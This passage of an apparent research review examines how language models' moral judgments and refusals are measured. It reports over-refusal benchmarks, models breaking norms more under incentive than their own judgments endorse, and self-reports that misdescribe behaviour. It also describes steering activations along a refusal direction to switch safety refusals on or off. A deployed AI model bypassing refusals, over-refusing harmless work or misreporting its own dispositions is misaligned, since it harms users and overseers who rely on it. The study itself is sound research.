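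*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) initially estimates a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 models. Each ability is scored so that higher is better by that benchmark's standard. A higher ability therefore means refusing more on a benchmark of harmful requests and refusing less on an over-refusal benchmark.

Responses to harmful requests alone may depend on several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench with latent-trait models that allow more than one θ. One allows any request to depend on any of the traits, and another assigns each request to one of seven traits according to the kind of harm. If seven traits predict the responses much better than one, a total HarmBench score hides differences such as that between a language model that is strict about weapons and one that is strict about harassment.

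None of these versions of θ separates norms from consequences, any more than d′ does.

### Tree scoring of the CNI dilemmas

The CNI dilemmas do vary norms and consequences independently, but the standard model gives all of them the same C, N and I. Chen, Lugu and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test*, combined the CNI tree with item response theory. Each respondent has three traits, θ_C, θ_N and θ_I, and each dilemma has a location β for each of the three branches. The probability that consequences decide respondent i's answer to dilemma j is

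C_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_C,i − β_C,j))).

The other two branches have the same form, and the path probabilities combine as before. Chen and colleagues print the formula without the first minus sign but interpret their results as if it were there. Without the sign, more sensitive people would be less likely to follow the consequences.

They fitted the model to published answers from 161 people to the 24 original dilemmas. The new scores correlated with the standard ones at 0.85 for C, 0.83 for N and 0.50 for I. The two methods therefore largely agree on C and N, but the correlations don't show that either is valid, because both sets of scores come from the same answers. The estimated locations differ so much between dilemmas that, for a person with an average θ_C, the probability that consequences decide the answer ranges from less than 1% to about 75%.

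Chen and colleagues report that the tree fits well when consequences come first and badly when norms come first. The norms-first version has a predictive score, the estimated log probability of answers the model had not seen, of −3,894. Guessing 50% for each of the 3,864 answers would score about −2,678, so the fitted model predicts worse than a coin toss. The poor fit is more likely to come from a fault in how they specified or estimated the model than from the order in which people think.

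The good fit of the first version is also weaker evidence for it than a good fit would be for the standard model. With three locations per dilemma, the tree can match almost any rate of action in each dilemma, so it no longer has to satisfy p1 − p2 = p3 − p4.

Tree scoring is attractive for language models because it gives every respondent a score. A model that always follows the norm has no defined I under the standard equations, but tree scoring would still produce a value for θ_I. That value would come almost entirely from the distribution the researcher assumes for the trait across respondents, because the model's answers contain no information about the trait.

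### Language models as a sample of respondents

Chen and colleagues had a sample of 161 separate people, but a comparable sample of language models is hard to assemble. If 54 of 56 models refuse a request, the request's estimated discrimination depends on which two did not. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* keeps pass-or-fail scoring because finer scores would require estimating more parameters from the same small pool of models.

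The models are not independent either. Many share training data, and some are versions of the same model. Meyer and colleagues count each size in a family as a separate respondent because developers train each one separately. That is reasonable, but if ten models are derived from one and still respond much as it does, their agreement should count as closer to one observation than to ten.

Repeating the test does not solve the problem. If a researcher runs two models 100 times each and treats the runs as 200 respondents, the data still contain only one comparison between models. Any request that one model usually refuses and the other usually answers will appear to have excellent discrimination, whatever the reason for the difference.

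Items may also work differently for models than for people, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. An item has this problem if respondents from different groups have the same θ but different probabilities of giving a particular response. "I like to go to parties" is a likely example, because a model may disagree for reasons unrelated to extraversion. On the Oxford scale, the statements about giving up a leg or a kidney ask people to accept a loss that a model could never suffer. A model's agreement may therefore be weaker evidence of impartial beneficence than a person's, and the same score would not show the same degree of it.

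The same problem can arise between groups of models. If one company trains its models to decline requests on a particular subject, those models may refuse them more often than other models with the same overall readiness to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests for this by simulating 5,000 sets of responses in which group membership has no effect. It counts a difference between groups as evidence of a problem only if the difference is larger than chance produces in the simulations.

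### Whether moral choices fit on one scale

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a more basic assumption, that a model's moral choices reflect any ranking at all. If a model picks disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disrespect for authority, it should pick disloyalty as worse than disrespect. Without this property, called transitivity, no set of scores for the three violations can match all the model's choices.

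Wasson and colleagues used seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and wrote short descriptions of acts that violate them. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the models chose which of two violations was worse. The researchers repeated this with six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 choice sets for each of five models. They turned off reasoning and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's output. They then applied three tests.

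| Test | Requirement | Choice sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | In every pair, the model follows one ranking with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most choice sets had weak or unstable orderings, and that the other four models' choices lack the structure needed to evaluate moral competence.

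The 60% pass rate in the first result is strong evidence of some structure. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, while 21 two-way choices have about 2.1 million possible outcomes, so a model with random preferences would pass about 0.2% of the time. But a model can fail the random utility test because of a trivial deviation. If it chooses A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, its choices fit a mixture of rankings only if it chooses A over C at least 98% of the time. At 97% it fails, although its choices are almost perfectly consistent.

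Presentation order has a more damaging effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care fell from the worst to the second-least bad. Transitivity alone cannot rule out a preference for one position. If the principles always appear in the same relative order, a model that always picks the first description will make perfectly transitive choices, and swapping the descriptions will reverse its ranking.

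When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, because the orderly hierarchy appears in the average but not in the separate sets. But averaging over the two orders of presentation is a standard way to remove position bias, and an average can reveal a weak tendency that other influences hide in each set. A better objection is that the models may have been ranking the severity of the acts rather than the importance of the principles, since human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty in every set.

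### Missing answers

All these methods need an answer to score, and models do not always give one. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) checks whether the reply to a multiple-choice item contains one of the options and, if not, searches for phrases typical of refusals. This separates refusals from replies that a program cannot read, but both result in missing data.

Statisticians classify missing answers by their cause. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes two relatively harmless kinds. Answers are missing completely at random if the gaps have no systematic cause. A researcher can then analyse the complete responses without bias. Answers are missing at random if the gaps depend only on something the researcher has recorded and can adjust for. The study used a questionnaire about learning, and its gaps looked completely random. A third kind, missing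 not at random, is more serious because the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself.

Refusals of moral questions could easily be of this kind. Suppose a model would rate three statements about instrumental harm at 6 and seven others at 2, but safety training makes it decline to rate the three it would have endorsed. The table shows its average score under different treatments of the refusals.

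| Treatment of the three refusals | Average |
|---|---|
| Use the answers the model would have given | 3.2 |
| Leave them out | 2.0 |
| Count them as 0 | 1.4 |
| Count them as the midpoint, 4 | 2.6 |

Every practical way of handling unanswered questions makes the model look more opposed to instrumental harm than it would if it had answered them all. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, a second model converted each reply to a number and recorded a 0 if there was no answer. Marraffini and colleagues do not say whether they removed these zeros before averaging. If they kept them, some of the low scores for instrumental harm may partly measure refusal.

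Removing the affected items from the test can also bias the results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, excludes every survey question that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions include the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked where they place themselves between left and right (14.9% declined) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). The remaining questions cover less sensitive matters, on which models and people may agree more.

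Refusals can also depend on settings unrelated to the trait. Most of the refusals in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* concerned two veterinary dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of 480 trials of these dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort, but none with a fixed reasoning budget. A study that drops unanswered items would therefore compare these reasoning settings on different sets of dilemmas.

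Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show that missing answers can hide the bias a test is meant to measure. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, then measured bias in the 720 replies. All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of questions, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the other set, it refused 58 and 33. Researchers usually remove refusals before scoring, which discards this difference in treatment. Including them did not fix this, because most of the scoring methods that could tell replies apart rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that Llama refused more often then looked better treated than it had with refusals removed.

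Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the scores of the completed answers. For a moral scale, a researcher could also report the lowest and highest averages possible given the missing answers. In the example above, filling the three gaps with 1s and then with 7s gives a range from 1.7 to 3.5, which includes the true value of 3.2.

Another approach is to model the refusals. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) first uses item response theory to estimate how likely a model is to decline each political question, then analyses the answers it does give. The first stage treats a tendency to decline as a sign of the same ideological bias the test is meant to measure. A model that avoids all political questions as a matter of policy would therefore look ideologically biased. Modelling refusal as a separate trait would avoid this assumption and allow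 researchers to estimate how closely refusal and bias are related.

Both the range and the two-stage model assume that there is a definite answer behind each refusal. This is usually plausible when a person declines to answer. A language model that refuses one prompt may answer a different one, as happened when Himmelreich reworded the trolley question, but that answer is a response to the new prompt and need not match any answer behind the original refusal.

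## Whether measured judgments predict conduct

If a high N means that a model is disposed to follow norms, it should predict that the model will also follow them outside the test. The accuracy of such predictions is called predictive validity. A score might accurately predict which of two models will refuse more often but not what one model will do in a particular case, or the reverse.

### Self-description and rated behaviour

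Personality questionnaires predict models' behaviour poorly, but this could be because their items describe human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. For 240 of them, the model rated a statement about itself, such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable", from 1 to 5. The other 60 described a situation and listed four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

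Contreras then applied factor analysis, which groups statements whose scores rise and fall together across models. A statement stayed in the questionnaire if it was related to one factor (a loading of at least 0.40) and only weakly to the others (below 0.30). This left 100 statements and five factors. The factors were nearly identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15, which shows that the answers are stable. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so other models might produce different factors.

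To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models judged all the responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows Cronbach's alpha and the correlations across models.

| Factor | Alpha | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges | Human ratings and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
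| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The questionnaire is highly reliable, but its average correlation with human ratings is only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness, the factor closest to refusal, covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People and judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those judgments. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the mismatch, because it would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.78.

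However, only four of the 20 prompts were about guardedness. One of the others asked for restaurant recommendations, which gives a model little reason to refuse. On the four relevant prompts, self-described guardedness had a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings (−0.05 to 0.62). Contreras treats this result as a hypothesis for later research because it rests on few ratings. The study shows that self-described guardedness does not predict how cautious a model seems in ordinary conversation, but leaves open whether it predicts refusals of borderline requests.

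Contreras also counted stock refusal phrases in the responses, but this measure failed validation. Models that used more of these phrases received lower human ratings for guardedness (−0.42), probably because the prompts elicited polite deflections more than outright refusals. The phrase count correlated at 0.39 with self-described guardedness, so without the human ratings it could have seemed to support the questionnaire. A scoring error in an earlier version of the study was similarly misleading, because it left some items unreversed and produced a positive correlation for guardedness that disappeared after correction.

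The format of the items also affected the results. Contreras ranked the models on the same topics by their ratings of statements and by their choices in the situations, and the two rankings were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). CNI dilemmas are more like the situations than the statements, so a model with a high N may not describe itself as following norms.

Models' scores on a set of dilemmas can fail to carry over to the same dilemmas in another format. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday dilemmas about a person whose gender and race were either stated as labels or had to be worked out from a logic puzzle. The models decided against that person 4.4 percentage points more often with puzzles than with labels, and the ranking of the models changed. The shift remained when the models had solved the puzzle correctly. Shafiei and colleagues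 infer that models are fairer when a prompt resembles a fairness test. Solving a puzzle could also disturb a model's answers, but they argue that this would have increased decisions in the person's favour as well, and those rose by only 0.9 points.

### What is right and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked models both what is right and what they would do, across 16 combinations of crime and relationship, from a minor offence by a stranger to a critical one by a relative. The models gave similar answers to both questions, so asking a model what it would do may be no closer to measuring its conduct than asking what is right.

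In one case, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right because burglary harms others and justice matters. It also predicted that people would not report the friend, out of loyalty. The model can therefore describe how loyalty influences people, even though loyalty has little effect on its own moral verdicts.

The study concludes that the models' decisions follow rigid moral rules more than social expectations. But these decisions are only stated intentions, and the models may have answered "Do you report it?" the same way as "Is it right?" just because both questions invite a respectable reply. Agreement between two stated answers adds little evidence that either predicts conduct. For the same reason, an N or C estimated from "Would you do it?" does not necessarily predict conduct better than one estimated from "Is it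 acceptable?".

### Judging and acting in the same scenario

The case of Dana, the hospital administrator, is one of 248 scenarios in which Reblitz-Richardson compared a model's judgments with its actions. In each scenario, breaking a norm brings some advantage, and the model judges the options in separate conversations from those in which it chooses between them. A judgment–action gap occurs when the model judges a norm-respecting option right but picks the violating one in most of 32 runs. Each scenario also has a second version without the advantage, which shows how much of the gap comes just from switching the model's role from judging to acting.

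OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed a gap between judgment and action in 19% of scenarios and 10% of the twins. A system prompt that ordered the violation raised the scenario figure to 58%. These rates cover only 136 scenarios in which OLMo's actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgment, so they do not measure how common the gap is overall. The confidence interval for the difference between scenarios and twins also reaches zero.

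The probabilities that the model assigns to the options give a more precise measure. If p is the probability of the violating option, the effect of the pressure on the gap is

E = (p when acting − p when judging) − (the same difference in the twin).

In the 136 scenarios, this gives (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. But as in Dana's case, OLMo had reasoned only before judging. To remove this difference, Reblitz-Richardson asked five models to answer with only a letter in both roles, using 586 scenarios that were not selected based on any model's behaviour.

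| Model | E | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |

Only Llama and OLMo showed a detectable effect. Telling a model to commit the violation raised the probability that it would do so by at least 50 percentage points in every model, so the test could detect a change in behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them must come from their post-training.

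The average effect is small, but it is larger in the scenarios that tempt a model most. In the scenarios selected this way for each model, E was 0.14 for Llama and 0.07 for OLMo after a correction for the selection. The formula for E subtracts any gap between judgments and actions that exists without pressure, so the two can differ even when E is zero. In the no-pressure twins of OLMo's 136 scenarios, the violating option was 5.5 points more likely when OLMo acted than when it judged, with only a letter as the answer in both roles.

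A CNI question about acceptability resembles the judging role. An N estimated that way could therefore overstate how well OLMo or Llama follows norms when it has an incentive to break them, and two models with the same N could behave differently under pressure. Researchers could check this by estimating N in both roles. This would still be a limited test of conduct, because the models in this study acted only by choosing a letter in a fictional situation. All five models are also fairly small.

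### Reasoning before and after the choice

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether moral reasoning narrows the gap. Before acting, Llama and OLMo generated either moral reasoning about what was at stake or a restatement of the situation that did not evaluate it. Compared with restating, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the violating option by 35 percentage points in Llama and 8 in OLMo. The two figures are not comparable, because OLMo reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning in 92% of runs. Adding one sentence that named the norm to OLMo's restatement lowered the probability by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of moral reasoning (the confidence interval for this share is 18% to 64%).

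Reasoning lowered the probability by about the same proportion in the twins, so it does not seem to counteract incentives specifically. But Llama's shift was large enough that an N estimated from one-word answers may not describe the same model when it reasons first.

In most of these scenarios, the option that breaks the norm is also the more harmful one, as in version p2 of the CNI dilemmas. Reasoning could therefore have made the models more sensitive to either norms or consequences. To find out which, Reblitz-Richardson used 264 further scenarios in which, as in version p1, breaking the norm prevents harm. Here the norm is an approval rule, and the harm is a loss to someone who is absent.

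Reasoning made violations less likely in both the original and the new scenarios. If it had only raised C, violations would have become less likely in the original scenarios but more likely in the new ones. OLMo's probability of breaking the rule fell by 8 points in the new scenarios, as it had in the original ones, and Llama's fell by 5. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it.

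Reblitz-Richardson concludes that reasoning moves actions toward the stated rule, whether or not the rule protects anyone. This conclusion fits OLMo's results best. Llama's shift was only about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios, which could mean that the loss also influenced its reasoning. The shift was mostly toward contacting the person who could give approval. The two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, such as length. A stronger preference for inaction could also explain the results in the new scenarios, where following the rule means letting events take their course. It explains the original scenarios less well, because Dana has to enter a number whether or not she is honest.

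The reasons a model writes for its choices depend on whether it writes them before or after choosing, so they may not directly show whether norms or consequences drive those choices. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found this difference in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two individuals or groups. Reasoning written before the choice appealed more to deontological principles, such as equal treatment or protecting the vulnerable, while explanations written afterward appealed more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved.

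Samway and colleagues had another language model sort the reasons into 16 types, eight for each moral theory. Its labels agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), but humans checked only the reasoning written before the choice. Errors in labelling the explanations written afterwards could therefore account for part of the shift. Some types are also debatable. Protecting the vulnerable counts as deontological, although someone who cares only about outcomes might do it to prevent the worst suffering.

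The reasons were also more consequentialist in dilemmas where the groups differed in size, because only then could a model cite the number of lives. A count of consequentialist reasons therefore does not estimate C. A model could explain every choice by its benefits and still choose the same way when those benefits disappear.

### Predicting its own refusals

If models could predict their own refusals accurately, researchers could ask them instead of testing them. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 base requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each model received every request in its original wording and two paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how many of the three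 wordings the model refused.

| Model | All requests | Refused none | Refused one | Refused two | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Gondil attributes the high overall accuracy to introspection, meaning that the models have some access to their own safety boundaries. But refusal was easy to predict for most of the requests. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at harm level 3 (borderline) and 57% at level 4 (likely harmful). If models never refused at levels 1 and 2 and always refused at level 5, someone who knew only the harm level could be right about 93% of the time by predicting refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance below. That matches Claude Sonnet 4 and beats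 GPT-5.2 and Llama. The evidence for introspection would be stronger if a model predicted its own refusals more accurately than another model could.

Llama predicted more refusals than it made, including for almost a third of the requests that it answered in all three wordings. Its predictions still separated the requests it refused from those it answered about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did, with a d′ of 3.29 against 3.25. Because Llama overpredicted refusal, a criterion c calculated from its predictions instead of its responses would be too low.

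The accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, in which a model declines part of a request, as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80% because Llama seldom refuses partially. GPT-5.2 may therefore be predicting whether it will object to a request rather than whether it will help.

Near the boundary, the predictions were hardly better than a fixed guess. If a model refuses one wording out of three, always predicting that it will answer is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% on these requests and Llama 55.6%, while the two Claude models did somewhat better. The models' confidence was not a reliable guide to the difficult cases either, since GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong.

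Gondil also concludes that refusal is rarely ambiguous, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But the design almost guaranteed this result, since three responses can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request that a model refuses half the time would appear to be always or never refused in a quarter of cases. A researcher would have to send each wording many times to distinguish a firm disposition from nearly random behavior.

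## Harm recognition and refusal inside the model

Researchers can record the activations of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and look for two separate signals, one for the harmfulness of a request and one for refusing it. This way, they don't have to rely on the model's predictions about its own refusals.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that changing the activations along one direction in each of 13 open chat models could switch refusal on or off. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found families of directions with this effect, not just one.

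This result did not establish what the refusal direction represents. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B toward refusal, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The steering may have made the model treat the question as harmful, or it may only have produced the wording of a refusal, which usually includes a reason.

### Two positions in the prompt

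Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's message to show that the model should now answer. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the message and at the last of these markers. At both positions, the model has access to the whole request.

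Requests that a model handles correctly can't separate harm recognition from refusal, because the model refuses all the harmful ones and accepts all the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined the model's errors, both harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused. These errors serve the same purpose as incongruent dilemmas. At each position, the researchers averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests, then checked which average was more similar to the activations for each error.

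| Error | At the end of the message | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the message thus group requests mainly by harmfulness, while those at the last marker group them mainly by whether the model refuses. This pattern appeared in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, although in Llama2 the grouping by refusal emerged only in later layers.

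Averaging this resemblance over all layers gives each request a harm score and a refusal score. In Llama2, the two scores rose together for requests the model handled correctly, but not for those it got wrong. Harmless requests it refused had negative harm scores, and many harmful requests it accepted had positive ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right dividing line, so the sign of a score close to zero means little.

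Other studies have found harm signals in requests that a model went on to answer. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at a middle layer classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous even though the model then gave a harmful answer. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a medical model's verbalized "thoughts", both while it read a request and while it answered. During reading, a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests that the model refused and none of the 20 harmless ones. But it also appeared for the six harmful requests that the model answered, so it didn't predict the response. Refusal language separated the refused requests from the answered ones, but only once the model was answering, when it appeared for all 14 refused requests and none of the six answered ones. With only 20 harmful requests, these rates are rough.

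### The reply-inversion task

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the signals affect the output, Zhao and colleagues turned each into a steering direction. The harmfulness direction is the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the message. The refusal direction is the corresponding difference between refused and accepted requests at the last marker. In Llama2, the cosine between the two directions averages about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

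Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. These refusals don't show what each direction does, because steering could have raised the model's estimate of the harm or made the words of a refusal more likely.

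The reply-inversion task tests whether steering raises a model's estimate of harm or only makes it more inclined to decline. The model receives a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. It must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, it should answer "No". Steering should change the answer to "Certainly" if it raises the estimate of harm, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to decline.

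In Qwen2, steering along the harmfulness direction changed answers to the new question from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The test is causal because the researchers changed the activations while keeping the text the same. It also separates the two directions. Steering along either one had made the model refuse ordinary requests, so if they were the same signal at different strengths, both would have moved these answers the same way.

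Steering backwards along the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", although the request had not become more dangerous. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for negative over affirmative replies. If so, it would be related to the bias toward answering "no" in moral dilemmas, but nobody seems to have tested this connection.

The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question and the markers. They used the whole input because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. Part of the contrast could therefore come from where they intervened. In a better-matched test, they took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and applied each direction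 to the same tokens. In both Qwen2 and Llama3, the direction from the end of the message changed the most answers to "Certainly". This supports a harm signal at that position, but the evidence that the two directions have opposite effects still comes from the less well-matched comparison.

Representations of harmfulness also appear to vary more across kinds of request than representations of refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions in Qwen2 for different categories of harmful request. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal. They then used harmfulness directions to steer the model toward judging requests about hate, harassment and violence harmless. The direction from the same category changed the judgment in every case, but the one from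 political campaigning did so in only 32%. A single harm score may therefore hide differences between kinds of harm.

### Evidence from other model families

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended these tests to newer models, including the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The harm signal in GPT-OSS-20B had a d′ of 5.01, meaning that harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harm direction in the model's activations. This d′ is calculated from activations, unlike the d′ that researchers calculate from refusal rates. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between them would classify more than 99% of requests correctly.

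The cosine between this harm direction and the refusal direction was 0.16, which is small but larger than the 0.01 or so typical of two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. The cosine also depends on where the refusal direction is measured. GPT-OSS's refusal and harm directions had a cosine of 0.977 at the end of the user's message and 0.49 within the model's written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson gives little weight to the highest figure because overlapping sets of requests define both directions there. The 0.16 also calls for caution, because the activations at the point of decision vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Directions from that position are therefore likely to differ from those in the message even if the model uses one to compute the other.

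Steering is therefore better evidence of a harm signal than the cosine. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply-inversion test with the harm direction and changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the Llama result failed a control that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. In that test, the harm direction changed no replies and pushed them slightly toward "safe", so only the Qwen result supports the causal claim.

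### What refusal responds to

Reblitz-Richardson also asked whether refusal depends only on a harm signal or on a wider range of moral information. The experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Exchanging activations between the two requests changes the model's internal refusal signal. A researcher can measure how much of this change chosen directions account for by exchanging only the part of the activations that lies along them.

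The chosen directions came from texts with and without moral content, including fables and everyday stories. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The comparison row uses the signal that precedes an approving or disapproving moral judgment.

| Number of moral directions exchanged | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change in the judgment signal | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
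| Share of the change in the refusal signal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Using more moral directions accounted for more of the change in judgment, but directions after the third added nothing for refusal. The harm direction alone accounted for 33% of the change in refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals respond to harm and not to the broader moral content that its judgments use. The pattern of results supports this, but the experiment had only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference in how much judgment and refusal depend on moral content was −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

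The other three models did not all follow this pattern.

| Model | Refusal change carried by moral directions | By the harm direction alone | Reblitz-Richardson's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 24% | 33% | Harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 59% | Broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 38% | Undecided |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Harm, from correlations only |

In Llama, moral directions accounted for about as much of the change in refusal (85%) as in judgment (79%). These figures come from layer 12, whereas the OLMo figures in the first table come from a later layer. At layer 12, OLMo's figures were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment, a much smaller gap than in the table. Llama's refusals still depend more on moral content than OLMo's at that layer, but the models differ less than the labels suggest.

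A second test uses the logic of selective influence. If a model can judge and refuse independently, interfering with its refusal signal should not change its moral judgments. In OLMo and Qwen, this interference changed accuracy on 48 moral questions by at most about 6 percentage points, within the range that Reblitz-Richardson expected from random interference. In Llama, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while random interference of the same size left it at about 75%. Yet Llama's directions for refusal and judgment were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. The two results come from different layers, so they don't strictly conflict, but a small cosine doesn't guarantee that two processes are independent.

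Judgment may also influence refusal. Interfering with OLMo's judgment signal raised its refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while interfering with five random directions changed none. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether judgment affects refusal or the judgment direction lies close to the refusal mechanism.

### A partial replication in six languages

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a model could recognise harm equally well in several languages but refuse harmful requests more often in some than in others. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They translated 100 pairs of malicious and harmless requests into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

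In the middle of the network, the harm directions for the languages were almost the same. Their cosine was about 0.95 between Indian languages and about 0.90 between Indian languages and English. With all languages combined, the absolute cosine between the harm and refusal directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. For single languages at a middle layer, it ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

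Steering along the harm direction made Sarvam refuse 65% of the malicious requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered. It refused only 4% of the harmless ones, and a random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13% of the malicious ones. The effect depended on adding the direction at every step of the answer, which suggests that this model's refusals form while it generates text, rather than being fixed once it has processed the prompt.

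This replicates Zhao and colleagues' result for harm but not for refusal, because steering along Sarvam's refusal direction worked in at most one of five attempts. That failure weakens the cosine as evidence that harm and refusal are separate. If the measured refusal direction doesn't control refusal, we can infer little about the mechanism that does from the angle between that direction and the harm direction.

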